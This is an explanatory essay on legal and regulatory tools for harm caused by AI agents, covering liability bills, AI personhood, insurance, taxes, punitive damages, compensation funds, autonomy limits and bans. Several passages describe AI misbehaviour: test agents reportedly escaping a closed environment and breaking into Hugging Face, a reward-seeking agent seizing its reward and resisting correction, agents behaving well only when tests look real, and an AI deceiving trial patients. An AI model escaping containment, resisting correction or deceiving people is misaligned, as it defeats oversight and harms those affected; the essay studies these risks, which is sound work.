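| CLAIM Act | Developer | Harm by the agent; reasonable care is no defence | Discussion draft, October 2026 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developer | It knew or should have known the agent could hack, and lacked reasonable safeguards | Announced September 2026; reports differ on whether the senators introduced it |
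| AI Agent Accountability Act | Operator | It knew the agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking | The same |
| AI LEAD Act | Developer; sometimes deployer | Depends on the claim, for example a defective design | Introduced September 2025 |
| Trump America AI Act | Developer and deployer | Failure to take care to prevent foreseeable harm | Discussion draft, March 2026 |

### The agent as a legal person

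All these proposals would make a human or a company pay. Some scholars have asked instead whether the agent itself could be held liable. The law already treats companies as persons that can own property and appear in court, so a legal person doesn't have to be human or conscious.

Lawrence Solum was the first to treat the question thoroughly, in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992). He asked whether an AI could serve as a trustee, who manages property for someone else's benefit. A human trustee who breaks the rules has to make up the loss, but an AI has no money of its own. Solum replied that it could carry insurance. He offered this as a thought experiment, because no AI at the time could have done the job.

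Teubner's narrower 2018 proposal would give an agent only the legal status that its role requires. The principal would be liable for harm resulting from the agent's own decisions, even if the principal did nothing wrong. This partial legal personality removes the technical obstacle to vicarious liability, because the agent can then commit a wrong for which its principal must answer.

In a 2017 resolution, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a legal status for at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots, as "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". More than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics objected in an open letter the next year. The Commission never proposed such a status, and in 2020 the Parliament said that AI systems did not need legal personality.

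Kovac objects that electronic personality would shield the humans behind the agent. In the invented accident with $10 million of harm, suppose the seller had registered each purchasing agent as a person with $10,000 in its account, and the law treated the agent as the only defendant. The victims would collect only $10,000. The seller would lose no more than that, so it would spend almost nothing on preventing the accident. This is the judgment-proof problem again, except that the firm can now create as many defendants with few assets as it likes.

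The objection doesn't apply to Teubner's version, in which the principal remains liable. It is also weaker if the agent must hold substantial assets or insurance. An agent with $10 million of cover could compensate the victims in full, and someone would have to pay the premium. If the insurer charged more for careless agents, the seller would have a reason to make them careful. But these benefits come from the insurance, and a law could require the seller or the user to buy the same policy without making the agent a person, much as British law does for self-driving cars.

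Legal personality might still help when nobody can work out who caused the harm. If five companies' agents together ruin a sixth company's stock, the victim could sue a registered agent without proving whose model made the mistake. Again, an insurance policy attached to the agent would work just as well. The case for personality is stronger for Weinstock's wolf, an agent with money and no owner. A court can't charge a missing owner, but it could seize the agent's account if the law recognised the account as the agent's.

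Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein defend broader rights in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They argue that an AI with its own goals would have more reason to cooperate with people if it could own property, make contracts and sue, because it would have something to lose. Unlike the other proposals, this would give the agent itself a reason to take care. But it works only if the agent wants to keep its property and expects to lose it after doing harm. Nobody has shown that today's agents reliably respond to such a threat. It is also unclear who would bear the loss when a thousand copies of one model are working at once.

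In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues suggest a compromise in which AI agents have legal duties but no rights, and developers design them to obey the law. A court could then find that an agent had broken a law against hacking even though no human intended the hack. Lawmakers would still have to decide who pays, but they could base liability on the agent's violation, the kind of wrong that Weil finds missing.

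Legislators have mostly opposed legal personhood for AI. Idaho banned it in 2022 and Utah in 2024, and a bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also stop AI systems from owning property. The Future of Life Institute's two model bills include a similar rule and bar the defence that a model "acted on its own". These rules remove the most obvious form of the shield that Kovac fears.

A limited company can still shield the people behind an agent. Anybody can set one up with very little money, let an agent run its business, and lose no more than they put in. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that some American states' laws would allow a company with no human members, controlled entirely by software. A state that refuses to recognise an agent as a person may still have to recognise the company that the agent runs. Courts would need Kovac's extended liability to reach the people behind the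 company, or the state would have to make the company hold enough money before it could operate.

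## Minimum assets, insurance, taxes and compensation funds

Lawmakers who doubt that firms will pay for the harm they cause can act in advance by requiring minimum assets or insurance, or by collecting a tax or a levy for a compensation fund. They can also let courts award damages above the victim's loss. Some of these measures are better at compensating victims than at making firms careful.

### Minimum assets

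Suppose a rule required every firm selling purchasing agents to hold at least $5 million. A firm with $2 million, whose agent could do $10 million of harm, would then have to find investors or leave the market. Shavell (2005) modelled a rule like this in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*. The rule keeps out firms with too few assets but doesn't change how much care the qualifying firms take. In the earlier invented example, a firm with $5 million would still spend $161,000 on care under the rule, when it should spend $230,000.

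A minimum-asset rule can do good by keeping poor firms out. The firm with $2 million expects to bear $169,000 for a service that costs society $569,000, so it would offer the service even if it were worth only $300,000. The rule would stop it from doing so, but would also stop it if the service were worth $700,000, when society should want the service even with the firm's low level of care. Shavell's main objection to minimum assets is that they block such worthwhile services.

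He also shows that a minimum is justified only if the average gain from the activity is smaller than the expected harm when nobody takes care ($1 million in the example). The best minimum is always lower than the full harm. A firm with $9.9 million in assets has almost the right incentives, so letting it operate does almost no damage, and some firms with that much offer something valuable. Requiring every firm to be able to pay for the worst accident would therefore be too strict.

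Shavell's model is about individuals whose wealth is fixed. Firms can raise capital, which makes a high minimum less costly, though they can also move assets out of the courts' reach. Shavell's result also depends on care making accidents rarer. If care makes them smaller instead, a complete ban on those who couldn't pay in full may be best, as Kim and Koh find in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*.

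A minimum asset requirement is useful against hazards nobody has foreseen because the regulator has to guess only how large the harm might be, not what will cause it. But $5 million would cover much less of the potential harm from 50,000 copies of an agent than from one, so the minimum would have to rise with use.

### Compulsory insurance

Under the usual form of compulsory insurance, a firm's cover and the assets it has left after paying the premium must together reach a required sum. If the sum is $10 million, the firm with $2 million must buy a little over $8 million of cover. How careful the firm is then depends on whether the insurer can observe its care. The table applies Shavell's model to the same invented firm, assuming that insurers charge exactly what they expect to pay out.

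| Firm with $2 million | Spending on care | Chance of accident | Premium | Cost the firm expects to bear | Expected cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $69,000 | 5% | None | $169,000 | $569,000 |
| Insurer can observe care | $230,000 | 1% | $81,000 | $330,000 | $330,000 |
| Insurer can't observe care | $31,000 | 7.3% | $630,000 | $761,000 | $761,000 |

An insurer that can observe the firm's care would charge it about $421,000 if it kept spending $69,000 on care, and $81,000 if it spent $230,000. Spending the extra $161,000 saves $340,000 in premiums, so the firm takes the best level of care.

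An insurer that can't observe care has to charge the same premium however careful the firm is. After paying the $630,000 premium, the firm has only $1.37 million left to lose, so it takes even less care than it did without insurance. Insurance weakens care in a richer firm for the more familiar reason that the insurer pays damages the firm would otherwise have paid itself.

Even then, insurance does some good, because the firm now bears the full expected cost of its service and no longer offers one worth $300,000. But it also stops offering the one worth $700,000, which would have been worth having if the firm had been uninsured and a little more careful. Shavell concludes that when insurers can't observe care, compulsory insurance may be better or worse than an asset requirement.

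He even suggests that forbidding liability insurance might be better. Cautious owners often want some cover. Without it, they would have more to lose and might take more care. The law already forbids insurance against criminal fines and some civil penalties. But a ban would hurt the tenant above the bakery, who could collect only what the defendants owned.

Insurers can observe some of the care that goes into an AI agent. Before selling a policy, they can check whether the agent has a spending cap, a list of approved products and complete logs. They can also test the agent and require notice when the seller changes the underlying model. They can less easily see whether anyone reads the logs or how hard the developer looked for new hazards. Cover for an agent therefore falls between the last two rows of the table, and is closer to the better of the two when the precautions are technical limits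 that an outsider can verify.

### Karnow's certified agents

Curtis Karnow proposed an insurance scheme for software agents in 1996. Developers would submit their agents to a certifying body, the Turing Registry, which would assess the risk and quote a premium that rose with the agent's intelligence and autonomy. Certified agents would carry an electronic certificate, and Karnow expected other systems to reject agents without one. If a certified agent was involved in an accident, the registry would pay whether or not anyone had been careless or could have foreseen the harm.

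This would help the yeast maker whose stock the bakery's agent spoiled, because it would only have to show that a certified agent was involved, not which precaution somebody had missed. Charging more for autonomy would also make users think about how much of it they need. If insurance cost $200 a year for an agent that asks before each purchase and $2,000 for one that doesn't, the baker might choose to approve each purchase herself.

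But autonomy is a poor measure of danger. A highly autonomous agent that can buy only flour is safer than a simple tool that sets morphine doses, so the premium would also have to depend on what the agent can affect. Each certificate covers only the version that the registry tested, and developers now replace their models every few months. The threat to shut out uncertified agents protects websites, but it doesn't protect people like the tenant who breathed chlorine, who had no chance to refuse the agent. The registry could also run out of money if one fault led to claims against thousands of certified agents at once.

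### What insurers sell and exclude

Some companies now sell something close to what Karnow had in mind. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched in 2025, audits AI agents against its own standard and arranges insurance for those that pass. That year Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering cover for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected, through insurers at Lloyd's of London. The insurance might pay out if, for example, a chatbot gave correct answers 95% of the time when Armilla assessed it but only 85% of the time later.

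That kind of insurance suits a tool whose performance declines, but it is a poor fit for the bakery accident, because the agent was performing as well as ever when it ordered the descaler.

Other insurers have tried to keep AI out of their ordinary policies. In January 2026, optional exclusions written by Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, became available. They let an insurer stop covering injuries and damage arising from generative AI under a business's general liability policy. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion in 2025, for claims against directors and professionals over practically any use of AI. A baker whose policy has such an exclusion may discover after the accident that it isn't covered.

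Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, nevertheless expected the market to grow, and favoured compulsory cover for certain uses. They pointed out that insurance allows firms too small to bear a large loss to adopt AI. They also distinguished agents that fail because they aren't capable enough from agents that pursue aims their users don't share. The first kind of failure should become rarer as models improve, but the second may become more harmful, so an insurer can't assume that a better model will cost less to cover.

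### Pricing a hazard with no loss record

An insurer can limit its losses without knowing what could go wrong by capping what a policy pays, say at $1 million. To set a premium, it also needs the probability of a claim, which it can estimate roughly from a record without accidents. When n independent trials have produced no accident, statisticians often use 3/n as a 95% confidence upper limit on the chance of an accident in the next trial. If 3,000 similar agents had each worked for a year without a claim, the yearly chance of a claim per agent would probably be below one in a thousand. Expected claims on a $1 million policy would then be at most $1,000 a year, and the insurer would add its costs and a margin for ignorance.

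That calculation fails for two reasons. Each new model starts with no record, and users may have switched to a newer one by the time 3,000 agents have worked for a year. The agents also aren't independent if they share a model. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 of them, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $1 million claim in a year. If the accidents are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, or $10 million. If they all come from one shared fault, the average is still $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in a year when the fault causes accidents.

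Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon described a similar limit in 2025. He said insurers could pay $400 million or $500 million for one company's failure, but not for a developer's mistake that led to thousands of claims at once. Insurers can protect themselves by capping their total payments for any one model. Victims then bear the losses above the cap, and firms have no reason to prevent those losses.

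### A tax equal to expected harm

A tax can make a firm pay for the expected harm of its activity even if it couldn't pay the damages. Suppose a firm with $100,000 carries on an activity with a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. If the harm occurred, the firm could pay only a tenth of the damages. But it can easily pay a tax equal to the expected harm, which is 1% of $1 million, or $10,000. It also has to pay the tax whether or not any victim would ever have traced the harm and sued.

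The state has to know the expected harm before it can set the tax, whereas with liability it only has to measure harm that has happened. Shavell (2010), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, considers this the main advantage of liability. The danger from a crane depends on its load, its crew and the number of people walking underneath, and no tax office could keep track of all that. It would tax something simple, such as how often a firm uses a crane, so firms with safe cranes would pay too much and firms with dangerous ones too little.

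Such a tax also gives firms no reason to be careful. If the state charged a fixed amount for each purchasing agent, a seller that blocked purchases of dangerous chemicals would pay as much as one that didn't. In Shavell's model, firms that face only the tax take no precautions, though they do less of the activity.

He would therefore apply liability in full and tax firms only for the expected harm they don't pay for through lawsuits. Suppose a solvent firm in the $10 million example expects courts to hold it liable half the time. It would spend $161,000 on care, which leaves a 2% chance of an accident and expected harm of $200,000. Liability would cost it $100,000 on average, so the tax should be the other $100,000. The firm would still take too little care, but it would no longer offer services that cost society more than they are worth.

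A hazard that nobody has identified defeats the calculation. The right tax is a sum over everything that could go wrong:

tax = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + p₃h₃ + …

where each p is the probability of one kind of accident and each h is the harm it would do. An uncontemplated hazard is a term that nobody has written down. If the known hazards of a purchasing agent came to $10,000 a year, and a mixture of descaler and bleach had a 1% chance of doing $1 million of damage, the tax ought to be $20,000. An official who hadn't thought of the mixture would charge $10,000. Adding a margin for the unknown is possible, but nothing in the formula tells the official whether to add 50% or 500%.

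Experience can replace some of this foresight. If a million agents did $50 million of harm last year, the state could charge the average of $50 per agent without sorting the accidents by cause. This works for small surprises that happen often, but the average won't reflect a rare disaster until one has happened.

Shavell thinks taxes are best suited to air pollution, because a tonne of a pollutant does roughly the same harm whoever emits it and victims can rarely trace the harm to a source. Harm from AI agents can be just as hard to trace, but it varies far more with what the agent is doing. Tax revenue also goes to the state, so it compensates nobody unless lawmakers set it aside for victims.

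### Punitive damages for a disaster that didn't happen

Some harms would exceed both a company's assets and any insurance policy. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of an AI system killing a million people. Ordinary damages can't deter harm on that scale. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil, who also helped write the insurance report, believes most of the expected harm from AI would come from such catastrophes. His *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes to "pull forward" this liability by charging for the risk when a smaller, related accident occurs.

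His example is an AI that runs a clinical trial. It can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces some of them, and they fall ill. They sue and win compensation. But a system willing to do this might have done something far worse, and its makers released it without knowing that it wouldn't. Weil would add punitive damages for that risk. Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives each plaintiff's share as

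S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

- N is the expected harm for which nobody could practically collect compensation.
- CP is this plaintiff's ordinary compensation, and CT is the total harm the defendant could be expected to do that courts can compensate.
- EP is how closely the plaintiff's injury is tied to the catastrophic risk. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the risk, EP is 1. If they cut the risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2.
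- EA is the average of that figure over all the harms that courts can compensate.

Suppose N is $1 billion, CT is $50 million, and one patient's compensation is $5 million, a tenth of CT. If her injury is tied to the risk as closely as the average injury, she receives a tenth of N, or $100 million, on top of her compensation. If it is tied half as closely, she receives $50 million instead.

The formula makes it unprofitable for the company to prevent only the small accidents. If it halved CT and left N unchanged, it would pay less compensation, but the remaining plaintiffs would share the same $1 billion in punitive damages. The company can reduce those damages only by reducing the catastrophic risk.

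Weil accepts an exception. A company that eliminated the small accidents would never face a plaintiff, so it would pay nothing for the risk that remained. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he agrees that companies might remove the warning signs without doing much about the danger, and he would give heavy weight to EP for that reason. A post from the Institute for Law & AI also concedes that liability works poorly for catastrophic risks that are unlikely to give any warning.

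N is also very hard to estimate. Weil wants evaluators to list possible routes to catastrophe, then estimate whether the system could take each one and how likely it would be to do so. The sum is a lower bound, since there may be routes that nobody listed. He also mentions more general signs, such as a tendency to deceive or to resist being shut down. Including these signs makes the scheme more useful against unforeseen hazards than a tax based on a list, because evaluators can think a deceptive system might cause a disaster without knowing how. But a jury would have to put a dollar figure on that suspicion, and expert witnesses could easily differ by a factor of a thousand.

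The sums may also be too large to collect. Under Weil's scheme, a company that created a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction would owe a millionth of the value of everyone's survival. If eight billion lives are valued at $10 million each, roughly the value that American agencies put on preventing a death, the company would owe $80 billion. Few companies could pay that, which is the same problem the scheme is meant to solve. According to Harvard College (2026), which announced a talk by Weil in February, his framework now also requires companies to carry more insurance as their models' dangerous capabilities increase.

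American courts would probably resist Weil's proposal, because they normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and his would apply to companies that had been merely unlucky or mistaken. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and the patient's $100 million is twenty times her compensation. Four years later, it ruled that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring people outside the case. A legislature could avoid some of these difficulties by making the payment a fine that goes to the government. That might also be fairer, since the patient has already been compensated and the people whom a catastrophe would kill receive nothing either way.

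### Funds for nuclear accidents, oil spills and vaccine injuries

Governments have already built compensation schemes for three industries whose accidents could ruin a company or drive it out of the market.

| Scheme | Who pays | How much | What a victim has to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Price-Anderson Act (1957) | The reactor operator's insurers, then all reactor operators | $500 million from insurers, then up to about $158 million per reactor; roughly $16 billion in all | After a serious release, harm and its cause, but not fault |
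| International oil pollution funds | The shipowner's insurer, then companies that receive oil by sea | Roughly $280 million per spill, or $1 billion in countries that joined a supplementary fund | Pollution damage from a tanker, but not fault |
| US vaccine injury programme (1986) | Buyers of vaccines, through a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease it prevents | $250,000 for a death; up to $250,000 for pain and suffering, plus medical costs and lost earnings | A listed injury within a set time, or proof that the vaccine caused it |

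The nuclear scheme collects most of its money after an accident. If one reactor does more damage than its insurance covers, the operators of all the others have to contribute, up to about $25 million per reactor each year. Victims can therefore draw on far more money than one operator owns. But the industry's total liability is capped at about $16 billion, and Congress would have to decide what to do about any harm above that. Compensation after the 2011 accident at Fukushima, in Japan, has come to several times that amount. American operators have never had to make these shared contributions. Claims and legal costs from the worst American accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, came to about $71 million.

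When operators share the cost of harm beyond the insured amount, each has less reason to prevent accidents at its own reactor, because it pays only a small part of that harm. But each also has a reason to worry about the other reactors, since it would help pay for their accidents. After Three Mile Island, the operators set up an institute that inspects and rates their plants. They had other motives too, since another accident could have turned the public against all of them.

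A similar scheme for advanced AI would have far fewer members. If eight developers had to raise $16 billion after an accident, each would owe $2 billion. That would give them a strong reason to inspect each other's safety work, though they might hesitate to show their own to competitors. The developer at fault would still pay only an eighth of the shared layer, the same as its most careful rival.

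The oil funds work in much the same order, but a different industry pays for the second layer. The shipowner is liable without fault, up to a limit that depends on the ship's size and reaches about $125 million. Owners of all but small tankers must be insured, and victims can claim directly from the insurer. The international fund pays what remains, or pays when the owner has no money. It collects from companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil a year by sea. They contribute by the tonne, whatever the condition of the ships they hire.

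The limits can be far too low. When the tanker *Prestige* sank off Spain in 2002, expected claims exceeded the fund's maximum by so much that it at first paid 15% of each established loss. Governments created the supplementary fund soon afterwards.

Congress created the vaccine programme after a wave of lawsuits in the 1980s led several manufacturers to stop making vaccines, much as suppliers of polymers later stopped selling to makers of medical implants. An injured person must apply to the programme before suing a manufacturer. By 2025 the programme had paid out more than $5 billion. The tax that funds it is the same for a safe vaccine as for a less safe one, so it gives manufacturers no incentive to take more care. Congress left safety mostly to the regulators who license vaccines and monitor them in use.

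The programme makes claims easier for victims of known hazards. It keeps a table of injuries for each vaccine, and if a listed injury appears within the stated time, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it. Anyone with an unlisted injury has to prove the cause, which is much harder. A similar table for AI agents would help the victims of the second chlorine accident more than those of the first, because the injuries could be added to the table after the first.

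A fund for agents would do better to copy Karnow's proposal and pay whenever an agent was involved, whatever kind of harm it did. It could then compensate the yeast maker even if twenty businesses' agents had reserved the same yeast and nobody could tell which of them had caused the loss. To preserve the incentive to be careful, the fund could charge more for agents with worse records or fewer limits. It could also pay the victim first and then sue whoever was responsible, as the separate American fund for oil spills does. It would recover money only if the defendant had some, so it would still need a rule requiring minimum assets or insurance.

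## Standards, registers, autonomy limits and bans

Insurance and compensation funds leave a firm free to run its agent as it likes, provided that somebody can pay for any harm it causes. Other proposals would restrict the agent before it does harm. Each needs a trigger, such as the sale of an agent, the number of steps it takes alone or the power of the model inside it. With such a trigger, lawmakers can restrict a type of agent without describing the accident they want to prevent, so the restriction can apply to hazards that nobody has named.

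### Standards and registers

Kovac proposes that regulators set general and sector-specific standards for how autonomous agents behave, and register both the agent and its principal. A general standard might forbid any agent to buy a hazardous chemical without a person's approval. A standard for food businesses might forbid agents to buy from packers whose allergen statements nobody at the business has read. These two standards would have prevented the chlorine and peanut accidents, but not the loss of the yeast, and they are easy to write now that the accidents have happened.

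Safety standards have usually come after accidents. In 1905 a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. The state adopted boiler rules two years later, and American engineers then agreed on a national code. The code required a boiler to be about five times as strong as its working pressure demanded. That margin also protected people from flaws no inspector had thought of, as long as those flaws weakened the boiler. A spending cap on an AI agent works similarly, because it limits the cost of any surprise that involves spending money. But an agent can do harm in many more ways than a boiler can, and a regulator still has to guess which quantities to limit.

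Victims can use a register to find out whom to sue. It doesn't prevent accidents directly, but a solvent firm that had expected to escape liability would take more care. In the earlier $10 million example, if courts held the firm liable for one accident in two instead of one in ten, the chance of an accident would fall from 10% to 2%. The regulator wouldn't have to know anything about the hazard for this to work, but a register wouldn't make a firm with no assets any more careful.

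The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, recommends something similar in its report *AI Agents*, called an "Autonomy Passport". Companies would need one before releasing agents with advanced capabilities such as handling money, controlling devices or running code. Because the requirement depends on what an agent can affect, it would apply to the bakery's purchasing agent, which is too ordinary for most of the other proposals to cover.

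Registers are most useful after the first accident. If the regulator knows which businesses run the same model, it can warn them all before the same fault does damage again. It would have to register each version of an agent and the firm that uses it, rather than every copy, because an agent may start a dozen sub-agents that exist for only a few minutes.

### Limiting how many steps an agent takes alone

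*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025) proposes a limit on the number of actions an agent may take before a human has to step in. Osogami, a researcher at IBM in Tokyo, is mainly worried about human extinction and irreversible global catastrophes, but the method could also apply to smaller harms.

Lawmakers have tended to judge how dangerous a model is by the amount of computing that went into its training. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, a general-purpose model counts as having "high impact capabilities" above 10²⁵ operations, unless its developer can show otherwise. A common estimate of the operations is

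training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values in the model, and D is the amount of training text, measured in tokens, or fragments of words. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, comes to about 4 × 10²⁵, which is over the line.

Osogami accepts that this worked reasonably well when a model's ability came mostly from training. But an agent can also become more capable by computing for longer while it works, for instance by trying many plans and keeping the best. Regulators could try to count that computing too, but would have trouble deciding where one run ends and the next begins. The bakery's agent might spend hours working out how to hold stock without paying, save the method in its notes and repeat it the next week with hardly any computing. Several firms might also run the same agent, which would make it more likely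 that one copy finds a dangerous loophole.

He therefore looks at actions. Designers decide what an agent can do, so they can leave out anything obviously dangerous and check that each remaining action is harmless by itself in normal conditions. The danger comes from combinations, whose number grows very quickly. An agent that can choose among 20 actions at each step has

- 400 possible sequences over 2 steps
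- 3.2 million over 5 steps
- about 10 trillion over 10 steps.

A tester checking a thousand sequences a second would finish the five-step sequences in under an hour but would need about 325 years for the ten-step ones.

In its simplest form, Osogami's rule permits sequences of T actions once there is enough evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions are very safe. With such evidence for sequences of nine actions, an agent could take ten before it had to consult a person. Its developer or deployer would give the regulator a list of the actions it may take, its limit and the evidence that shorter sequences are safe. Nobody would have to monitor the state of the world, which is one attraction of the scheme. Osogami argues that such monitoring would be hopeless anyway, because people can't list everything that might cause a global catastrophe and so wouldn't know what to watch.

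The number of possible sequences is the reason for the rule, but it also makes the rule hard to apply. There are 512 billion nine-step sequences, so any evidence about "all" of them must come from a sample. A sample of past runs shows what agents usually did, but a new model on a new task may do something else. Similar length is also a weak reason to think that two sequences are similarly safe. Osogami concedes that a longer sequence isn't always more dangerous, and claims only that the number of dangerous sequences grows with length.

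The limit would have stopped the bakery's yeast accident but not its descaler accident. Buying the descaler took perhaps four steps (search, compare, order, pay), and a limit low enough to prevent that would make the agent useless. To hold the yeast, the agent had to renew its reservations with ten suppliers every hour, which comes to 720 renewals over a three-day weekend. A limit of 50 actions would have interrupted it within five hours, and the baker would have seen a list of reservations that made no sense. A limit on steps is therefore much better at catching harm that builds up than at catching a single bad decision.

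Developers would also have to decide what counts as a step. Osogami suggests counting only actions with a real effect outside the system, such as a call to another company's software. But an agent that writes and runs a program has taken one action, even if the program places ten thousand orders. He argues that an agent isn't fit for deployment if its list of actions is too open-ended to check, which would rule out many of the coding agents now on sale.

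Osogami would count the actions of a team of agents together. He has no solution for agents whose actions combine by accident, as when twenty businesses' agents all reserve the same yeast. He also suggests that an agent could count its own steps and shut itself down at the limit, though he lists reliable stopping as an open problem. After the intrusions of July 2026, it would be unwise to leave the counting to the agent, but a separate program could do it.

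In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) treat agency as a property separate from intelligence, and propose measuring and controlling it directly instead of counting what a system does. A developer couldn't get round an enforceable ceiling on agency by redefining a step, as they could with a step limit. But the ceiling would be only as good as the measurement, and a regulator can check a count of purchases far more easily than a measurement of a model's agency.

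The idea of limiting AI autonomy is older than today's agents. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) suggested that society might agree on a threshold of agency and keep systems above it out of energy, the military, finance, health care and criminal justice. A highly autonomous agent could then buy flour but not run a power station. Regulators would need to recognise that a mistake at the power station could be very harmful, but they wouldn't have to predict what would go wrong.

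### Autonomy as a design choice

A limit on autonomy would be pointless if powerful models were bound to act alone. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, argues that they aren't. A developer can decide how much a given model does without its user. The essay classifies agents by the role left to the user:

- an operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help
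- a collaborator shares the planning and the work
- a consultant gives advice when the agent asks for it
- an approver steps in only when the agent is stuck or wants to do something consequential
- an observer can watch, and can use an emergency off switch.

The bakery's agent could keep the same model and tools and start asking before it buys from anyone new.

The essay separates autonomy from agency, which it links to the tools an agent has. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, even if it runs all day unsupervised. A regulator can therefore limit either an agent's autonomy or its agency. Limiting agency is usually more reliable for hazards nobody has named, because approval helps only if someone recognises the problem. The baker would probably have approved the descaler, since it was a cleaning product at a good price. The essay acknowledges that it can be hard to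 tell which actions are consequential enough to need approval, and that bored users may approve anything.

Its main proposal for governance is an "autonomy certificate". A government institute, a non-profit or a company would certify the highest level of autonomy at which a particular agent may operate, given its model, tools and surroundings. The developer would submit the agent with evidence that it won't exceed that level, and would have to renew the certificate after giving the agent a new tool or moving it to a new setting. A certificate would be more informative than a register entry, which may show only who is responsible.

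In the proposed test for these certificates, the tester first runs the agent without help and rates it at the highest level if it succeeds on enough of the tasks. If it fails, the tester gives it more and more help until it succeeds, and the amount of help determines the level. A clumsy agent that never asks for help would fail the first round, so it could get a lower autonomy rating than a competent one, even though it is the kind of agent people most need to watch.

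The essay doesn't rule out the highest level of autonomy, but it accepts that the risks may outweigh the benefits in most cases. Human intervention can make the result worse if the information is too complex for the user to follow. Developers might also be justified in running such an agent in a closed environment where its actions can't affect anyone outside, although OpenAI's test environment was also meant to be closed.

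### Banning fully autonomous agents

Mitchell and colleagues would ban the development of fully autonomous agents, the last step on a scale that starts with a simple processor. They considered how values such as accuracy, privacy and safety are affected as people hand over more control, and concluded that the risk to people rises with the control they cede. One of their examples comes from 1980, when American computers wrongly reported that more than two thousand Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews ran to their stations before people compared the warning systems and realised that the alarm was false.

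The example suits unforeseen hazards because nobody had to predict that particular computer fault; people only had to be in a position to doubt the machine. But it doesn't establish that risk always rises as people cede more control, because whether supervision reduces risk depends on how good the supervisor is compared with the agent. Suppose the bakery's agent makes 10 harmful orders in every thousand. The baker reviews them, catches six and introduces two mistakes of her own, which leaves six, so her review is worth having. If a better model makes only three harmful orders per thousand, and she catches two but still introduces two mistakes, three remain and her review hasn't reduced the number.

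The argument also needs the premise that the last step brings too little benefit to justify its risk. Mitchell and colleagues may be right about that for agents with access to weapons or power grids. It is less obvious for an agent that writes and runs its own code to search for new antibiotics in a simulation, yet a ban on everything above a certain level covers both kinds of agent.

The ban would also miss the agents that have caused trouble so far. The bakery's agent is one level below those the ban covers. The agents that broke into Hugging Face arguably reached the top level once they had escaped, but OpenAI had built them with limits, which failed. To prevent that, a ban would have to cover agents that are able to break their constraints, whatever their makers intended.

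### Banning agents that nobody can test safely

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science*, proposes banning developers from building sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents". Such an agent is an algorithm designed to produce plans, and it prefers plan A to plan B when it expects A to do more for a given goal over a long period. The paper's other authors are the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield.

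Michael Cohen, the lead author, explained their worry about what such agents have reason to do in a 2024 podcast from the Center for AI Policy, using agents that learn from rewards. A very advanced one is likely to be extremely good at maximising its reward, and to be sure of getting that reward, it has to remove anything that might interrupt it. If the bakery's agent earned its reward whenever the inventory program showed a full storeroom, it could buy supplies or take over the program. If it took over the program, it would have a reason to stop the baker from correcting the figures. The chance that somebody interferes never falls to zero, so the agent could always do more to protect itself.

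Cohen expects this behavior only from an agent that meets several conditions. The agent has to understand the world at least as well as people do, gather information when the benefit justifies the effort, and be open to the possibility that interfering with its reward would benefit it. It must also be able to experiment with its own inputs without losing too much, and have some way of taking over. The argument also requires a model that pursues reward for its own sake, which training by reward may not produce. In 2024 Cohen was somewhat reassured that chatbots owed their strength mainly to imitating human text. There is less reason for reassurance now, because reinforcement learning has driven much of the later progress in coding and mathematics.

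The case for a ban rather than a safety test rests on a dilemma. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from the Berkeley research centre where Cohen was a fellow, asks how anyone could find out whether an agent would try to escape human control without giving it a chance to do so. Giving it a real chance may end in disaster, while an agent that notices the chance is fake will behave well until it is released. Cohen expects that tricking agents would work for a time, so researchers could publish successes for years and still learn nothing about the first agent clever enough to see through the trick.

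The July intrusions bear on both halves of this dilemma. OpenAI's agents misbehaved during a test, so testing did reveal a dangerous tendency, which Cohen and colleagues had thought unlikely with sufficiently capable agents. But the agents also reached real companies, which is the danger of a test that gives agents a real chance to misbehave. Perhaps they weren't capable enough to hide what they were doing, in which case the warning still applies to later models. The July tests don't prove that testing works.

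Cohen and colleagues write in their abstract that the government would need powers to require reporting and to control both the production of such agents and the resources needed to build them. On the podcast, Cohen suggested that officials should list the capabilities that would let an agent escape, then estimate how much computing and what kind of training would produce them. Developers could freely build anything below that threshold, as well as systems that only imitate people. He was vague about where the threshold should be, mentioning both "10 to the 20 something" and "maybe 10 to the 30 something" operations. Osogami's objection applies here too, because an agent may gain much of its ability after training.

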